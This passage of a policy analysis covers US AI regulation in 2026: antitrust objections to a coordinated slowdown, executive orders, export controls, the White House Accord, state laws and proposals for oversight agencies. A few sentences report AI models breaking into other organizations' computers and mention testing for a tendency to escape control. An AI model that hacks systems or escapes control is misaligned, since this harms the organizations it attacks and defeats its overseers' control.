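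As of October 3, the companies had not responded. The court had also not certified a class, which it must do before the four plaintiffs can represent anyone else. Levine lists October 14 and 15 as the deadlines for the companies' responses and December 23 as the date of the first case conference.

### The response in Washington

The companies found little support in the government. On September 15, three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson gave this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In his view, the regulation would keep newcomers out, and the exemption would let established companies stop competing with one another.

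President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. Ferguson fears that the rules would protect the leading companies, but Trump asked why industry leaders would want rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Both fears are reasonable, because a very strict limit could ruin a company that has borrowed heavily to grow, while a mild one with expensive paperwork could protect it.

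Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that other senators, however, had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year. It had not become law by the time of the lawsuit, and the plaintiffs stress that Congress has enacted no exemption.

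The administration's language hardened in October, when Law360 ran the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat, in business slang, is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company. According to Law360, the companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one, limited to certain conversations. The difference matters because a waiver for talking about safety would not obviously cover an agreement to train less.

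### Exemption, guidance or a duty to stop

Congress could pass an exemption, as it has for farmers' cooperatives and parts of the insurance business. A 1984 law gives more limited protection to companies that register a joint research venture. They face the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, and pay only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit. This protection suits joint work on safety better than a promise to do less research.

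Federal agencies can't suspend the Sherman Act, but they can explain how they intend to enforce it. Felstead suggests new guidelines on when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several commenters asked them to protect safety work by AI labs. A company can also submit a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

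Another option is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross certain capability thresholds. Labs could comply without agreeing on anything with each other, so most of the antitrust problem would go away. The statute would also be a common rule, the policy that reduced the risk most in Gan's model.

The remedies differ most in whom they would stop from suing:

| Remedy | Protects against federal agencies | Protects against private and state lawsuits |
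|---|---|---|
| Exemption by statute | Yes | Yes, if Congress also overrides state law |
| Agency guidelines | Mostly, until the agencies change them | No |
| Business review letter | Mostly, for one plan | No |
| Legal duty to stop | Yes | Largely |

Private citizens brought *Buist*, so guidelines would not have prevented it. Guidelines might have helped the defense, since judges often take the agencies' views seriously, though they are free to disagree.

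Informal encouragement from the government offers even less protection. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and later said that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that such approval gave them no immunity. A voluntary arrangement such as September's White House Accord could raise the same problem if companies relied on it to justify slowing down together.

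Antitrust experts seem to prefer agency guidance, the weaker protection, to a formal exemption. For *AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked specialists from across the political spectrum whether competitors need special protection to slow the release of new capabilities for the sake of safety. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. At least one would accept either.

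One respondent who opposed an exemption cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another expected Congress to write a rule that technology would soon make obsolete, and preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it. A third suggested that a standard-setting organization could handle safety within existing law.

Several experts thought the rule of reason was already enough to distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel. One replied that this would mean weighing harm to competition against benefits unrelated to competition, which the engineers' case may forbid and which agencies aren't qualified to do. If that's right, guidance can offer less assurance than its supporters hope, because the agencies would be describing a defense that courts don't recognize.

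The Chamber picked the experts, so their answers are a better guide to the arguments than to what antitrust lawyers generally think. Miller, a practicing lawyer, likewise thinks in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. That may well be true of shared tests and research, but it is harder to see how it could be true of a binding agreement to slow down.

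A legal duty to stop fits the positions of the different sides better than an antitrust exemption does. The plaintiffs don't object to AI companies seeking regulation. One of the Chamber's experts called for rules set in advance because developers' own incentives had failed. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term.

### A cartel in the making?

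Critics such as Hanley and Rao, and the writer Cory Doctorow, suspect that AI companies are forming a cartel. The suspicion has an economic basis, because an agreement to slow down would be profitable even for companies that weren't worried about a disaster.

Suppose four developers each earn $20 billion a year from customers after the cost of serving them, and each spend $18 billion on research to keep up with the others, leaving a profit of $2 billion. If all four agree to halve their research spending, each makes a profit of $11 billion without raising prices. The critics can also quote Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

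That phrase can also be read innocently. As in the earlier four-firm example, a developer that fears a disaster can gain from a common rule but lose by holding back alone. Its fear of disaster can be real even if fear of its rivals keeps it from acting alone. Motives are therefore a poor test, since sincere and cynical companies would sign the same agreement.

The terms of an agreement would be better evidence of whether it served a cartel. A cartel would have little use for an agreement that left prices alone, applied only to models that had failed a published test, gave the decision to an outsider and ended when the danger had passed. An agreement with no end date that let its members decide who else could train a frontier model would be very useful to one. Felstead, who wants to make safety agreements possible, also opposes a general exemption and asks for conditions that would exclude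 ordinary collusion.

A pact among the four defendants would also work poorly as a cartel, because it would leave out Meta and every Chinese developer. Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed ones in December. If the four paused for a year and that model's developer did not, customers could have a better model for free by spring. The pause would then fail both as a cartel and as a safety measure.

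This gives Ferguson's objection more force than it first seems to have. An exemption alone would let the leaders slow down but wouldn't protect them from newcomers for long. Combined with licensing rules that newcomers couldn't afford to meet, it could protect them for years. But a pause would have to bind newcomers too if it were to make the world safer. A government would therefore need some rules that apply to newcomers, and it would have to make sure that a small developer with a safe model could pass the test as cheaply as a large one.

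### Limits on capability

The labs have continued to discuss limits despite the lawsuit. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) adds that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

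Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. If the probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity that no lab's model could go below without proof of its safeguards.

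Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into networks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so labs that had reached the limit could keep making their models more capable.

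Under current law, a direct agreement on such a limit would belong with the formal pauses that Felstead considers riskiest, because it would be a promise between competitors about how good their products may become. A single number would make cheating easier to detect, but it would also make it easier for a plaintiff to show what the companies had agreed to. The safeguards condition helps somewhat, because a lab could keep improving its models once it had shown they were safe. A legislature could impose the same limit without any agreement between the labs, though Kaplan's objections to the yardstick would apply equally to a law.

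## Regulating conduct and leaving the number of firms alone: the United States in 2026

No American law yet limits how capable an AI model can be. In 2026 the federal government instead tried to influence how developers test their models and when they release them, and took no position on how many developers there should be.

### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

The federal effort began with fears about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with far stronger hacking abilities than earlier ones. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models.

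Under the order, the NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. A developer that declines faces no penalty, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the administration could lawfully have imposed licensing only under an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

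A draft from May allowed up to 90 days for the review, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If the best open-weight model is three months behind the leader, as Raschka estimated in December, a 90-day wait could use up the leader's whole advantage, and a 30-day wait could use up a third of it. The loss would be smaller if the developer did its own final testing during the same month.

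On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, perhaps because it had no reliable way to screen out foreign users, some of whom live in the United States. Unlike the June 2 order, export controls carry heavy penalties, including a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, after 19 days.

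Lee writes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that the big question after June 12 was whether the government had singled out Anthropic or would treat the whole industry this way. OpenAI's next release suggested that it had not singled out Anthropic. On June 26, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. No law required this. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and didn't think such a process should become the "long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

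### Is this licensing?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that published the fullest version of the argument, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner accepts that no single step created a license. But officials now set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. Anthropic's withdrawal showed other developers what could happen if they didn't cooperate.

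This argument's weak point is that OpenAI never refused, so nobody knows what the government would have done if it had. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. But people with very different politics reached the same conclusion about licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls the order an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but criticizes this method as arbitrary and after the fact.

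The administration finished the framework in early August and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on reports and an unnamed source. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. The government then keeps it in a high-security environment, where even the developer's employees have limited access during the review.

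That last provision could address the danger, which many proposals miss, that a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. But a review of a nearly finished model comes late, because most of the internal use may already have happened.

Taking part also exposes a developer's trade secrets to scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* expects participants to receive closer help with security but also face harder questions about how they designed, trained and attacked their own models. It warns that storing these details in government systems would make those systems an attractive target for hackers.

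In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Secrecy can affect the structure of the industry, because officials who can hold back one company's model without giving reasons can move customers to its competitors. Conner imagines a president blocking one company's release while approving a rival's because his family has invested in the rival. There is no evidence that this has happened. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts when it restricted Anthropic's models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the restriction was a safety decision or a punishment. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's approach as a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

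More openness would reduce this danger without revealing the tests to hackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold for computing power or capability, so developers know whether their models are under review. Conner proposes that Congress let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight from the security agencies to a civilian agency.

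### The White House Accord

The administration's next measure asked companies to supervise themselves. On September 29 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Their companies agreed to set up four layers of control over frontier models:

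1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

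The fourth layer might have helped at OpenAI. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed insiders' safety concerns, and that some months later its models started breaking into other organizations' computers (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee in direct contact with the safety staff would be more likely to hear such warnings. But the board could also ignore them, and the auditor reports its findings to the board rather than to a regulator.

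The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but sets no date or condition for doing so.

In Gan's model, audits like these could lower the risk without slowing the race. A voluntary accord also doesn't cover developers that don't sign it. The six signatories included neither Amazon nor any Chinese developer, although Amazon and the Chinese company behind Kimi both release models that anyone can download. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, which was awkward for four of them because their customers had sued them 11 days earlier for coordinating.

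### State laws

State laws set penalties in advance. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

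New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also focuses on developers with over $500 million in revenue. It requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These sums are tiny for the leading developers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The laws probably work more through publicity. If a company publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, employees can expose this and the state can sue.

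Neither state's law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Anthropic supported both laws and a similar bill in Illinois, but Amodei now thinks transparency is no longer enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

### Three proposed agencies

In June and July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for an outside body to oversee frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the plans by the existing body that each most resembles:

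| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing body | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Who would pay | Presumably taxpayers | The industry | Unclear; member governments fund the IAEA |
| Who would decide | A federal agency | A standards body under federal oversight | An international forum led by the United States |
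| Power to block a release | Yes, from the first day | Not at first | Indirect, by refusing certification |

In an essay published on June 10, Amodei compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He proposes that independent testers check each frontier model for help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, a tendency to escape control, and an ability to automate AI research, which could make the other dangers worse. A government agency could then block a model or withdraw one already on sale. The proposal would openly give the government the power it used against Anthropic on June 12, and would require it to follow published standards when using that power.

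Hassabis's body would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Starting with voluntary reviews would let it begin sooner, but a developer in a close race could skip the review when it mattered most. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for brokers under a federal agency's supervision. Its members fund it, so it doesn't depend on Congress for a budget. An AI body funded the same way could afford to compete with developers for technical staff, but it would depend on money from the companies it reviewed.

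Altman's forum would certify countries as well as companies, and those without certification could lose access to frontier models and to markets. It is the only one of the three designed mainly for other countries. The June export controls showed how strong this leverage could be. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the controls prompted the British government to study how much its economy would suffer without the best American models. This leverage might also make other governments reluctant to join a forum led by Washington.

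OpenAI's plan for oversight within the United States is weaker than Amodei's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its proposed evaluator couldn't block a release, and policymakers would still have to build most of what the system needs to work. An evaluator that can't block releases can still embarrass a company, but it can't make a developer wait when its rivals are about to launch.

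### Who can afford the rules?

On paper, all these measures leave the number of developers alone. They may not do so in practice, mainly because much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. A company needs lawyers, security staff and auditors whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Suppose that compliance costs $50 million a year and that two developers each keep 20% of their revenue as profit before paying it. These numbers are invented:

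| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Profit before compliance | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.5% | 25% |
| Profit after compliance | $1.95 billion | −$10 million |

The rule barely affects the large developer, but the small one has to raise its prices, find new investors or close. If it closes, the large developer may earn more from the customers it picks up than it spent on compliance. O'Brien and Miller reported in 2023, when OpenAI and others were discussing licenses for powerful models, that experts and smaller competitors feared this.

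In an exchange that Kahn describes, Sacks accused Anthropic's Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. By this account, Anthropic is using fear of AI to get rules that only it can easily follow. Sacks also warned that an agency would create long queues for model approval, and that China would not accept the same delays.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a set level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most capable models. California's revenue threshold, for example, would exempt the small developer in the table from the most expensive duties.

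But a threshold can discourage developers just below it from growing. Suppose the whole $50 million cost begins at $500 million of revenue. A developer just below that level makes $100 million in profit, and one just above it makes $50 million. After crossing the threshold, a developer would have to reach $750 million of revenue to make $100 million again. It might prefer to sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department, which would reduce the number of firms. The government could reduce this effect by phasing the duties in, or by paying for the tests and charging developers in proportion to their revenue.

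A revenue threshold can also exempt a dangerous model, because a developer with modest resources can sometimes match much richer ones, as DeepSeek did. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover such a developer, but the developer would then have to pay for the tests that the revenue exemption was meant to spare it. A public testing service would address this problem better than either kind of threshold.

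Kahn's answer to Sacks is that many regulated industries stay competitive. For example, San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, which are probably easier for large chains to follow. But losing one of three frontier developers would change the AI industry far more than losing a hundred restaurants would change the city's restaurant industry.

Paperwork probably costs firms at the frontier too little to matter much. In the first section's illustration, staying at the frontier cost each firm $15 billion, so another $50 million for paperwork would add a third of a percent. A long wait for approval could do more harm. If a startup spends $100 million a month, each month of waiting costs it another $100 million, and it may have no other product to sell. Google can keep selling advertising and its older models. Neither Sacks nor Amodei gave a figure for compliance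 costs in their exchange, so the size of the effect is still a guess.

The August framework shows that it can be hard to predict even whether a rule will help or hurt companies that are trying to catch up. The framework seems to exempt open-weight models, which could help some of these companies because they would have fewer rules to follow. But Nolan reports that some of them fear the exemption will hurt them, since customers may prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The exemption would also leave the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most outside the framework.

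### A weak rule that makes products less safe

Rules can also change how companies in different layers divide the work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a generalist, which develops a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use, such as a medical chatbot sold to hospitals. The generalist first brings the model to a safety level b₀, and the specialist then brings it to a final level b₁. The two share the revenue, which is higher for a safer product.

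In the simplest version, their profits are

generalist: δrb₁ − c₀b₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rb₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)².

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the generalist's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. The costs are quadratic, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the two firms split the revenue evenly, an extra unit of safety brings each firm half a unit of revenue. Each firm then adds 0.25 units of safety, because beyond that further work would cost more than it earned. The final safety level is 0.50.

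Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49. If the generalist does nothing, the specialist has to do all the work. This leaves it with almost no profit, but it still does slightly better than by dropping the product. The generalist gets half the revenue without spending anything on safety, which is better for it than doing its share. So it stops, and the rule makes the product slightly less safe. The last column shows what happens if the regulator also sets a minimum for the generalist, with floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist:

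| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Floors for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the generalist | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Generalist's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

In the paper's version of the example, the firms also bargain over how to split the revenue, and safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49. With an even split, a weaker floor of 0.38 lowers final safety further, to 0.38, because the generalist still prefers to leave all the work to the specialist. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the generalist would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. A floor above 0.50 makes the product safer, as intended.

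Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever the two firms share the revenue and have costs of this form. They also find backfiring in simulations where firms choose both the product's performance and its safety.

When the regulator sets a floor for both firms, each earns more than it would without a rule. They couldn't get the same result by promising each other to do the work. If the generalist did its 0.50 units first, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25 than by keeping its word. The generalist would expect this and do less from the start. A rule that binds both firms prevents this, which gives companies another honest reason to ask for regulation.

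The weak rule also eliminates nearly all of the specialist's profit and increases the generalist's. Legislators who regulate only the companies that use AI, perhaps to avoid burdening its developers, could therefore shift profit to the more concentrated layer of the industry.

The model has only one generalist, though. A hospital supplier with several to choose from could switch away from a developer that had stopped doing safety work, so backfiring is probably a greater danger where there are few developers. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety and that regulators can measure it exactly, so it fits medical chatbots better than catastrophic risks. The federal measures of 2026 apply mainly to frontier developers, so they avoid this particular mistake.

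### Inspecting a few large firms

A small industry is also easier to supervise. Aviation gives some evidence for this, since the FAA fell behind on routine inspections when new airlines multiplied after deregulation. In AI, Trump could bring together the heads of five large model developers and the leading chip designer in September. With 50 developers, a similar accord would have taken much longer and left out many more of them.

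But a regulator that oversees few companies also comes to depend on them. The FAA let employees of Boeing, the only American maker of large airliners, do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had the expertise. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators later blamed failures at both the company and the agency. The government could ground the plane, but it had no other American manufacturer to turn to.

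AI regulators would start with a similar disadvantage. According to Axios, the leading developers already have the lawyers, technical staff and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process. Nolan's source says that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the August framework. That means officials heard mostly from the companies with the most to gain from a favorable rule. This doesn't prove capture, and the government's treatment of Anthropic shows that large companies aren't guaranteed a friendly regulator.

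Auditors could also become dependent on the developers they audit. If six developers of equal size share one auditing firm, each provides a sixth of its income. If only three share it, each provides a third, and the firm may hesitate to fail a client that large. Hassabis's industry-funded body would have the same weakness if developers could withhold their fees. A compulsory levy, with the regulator choosing the auditor, would remove that threat without requiring more developers.
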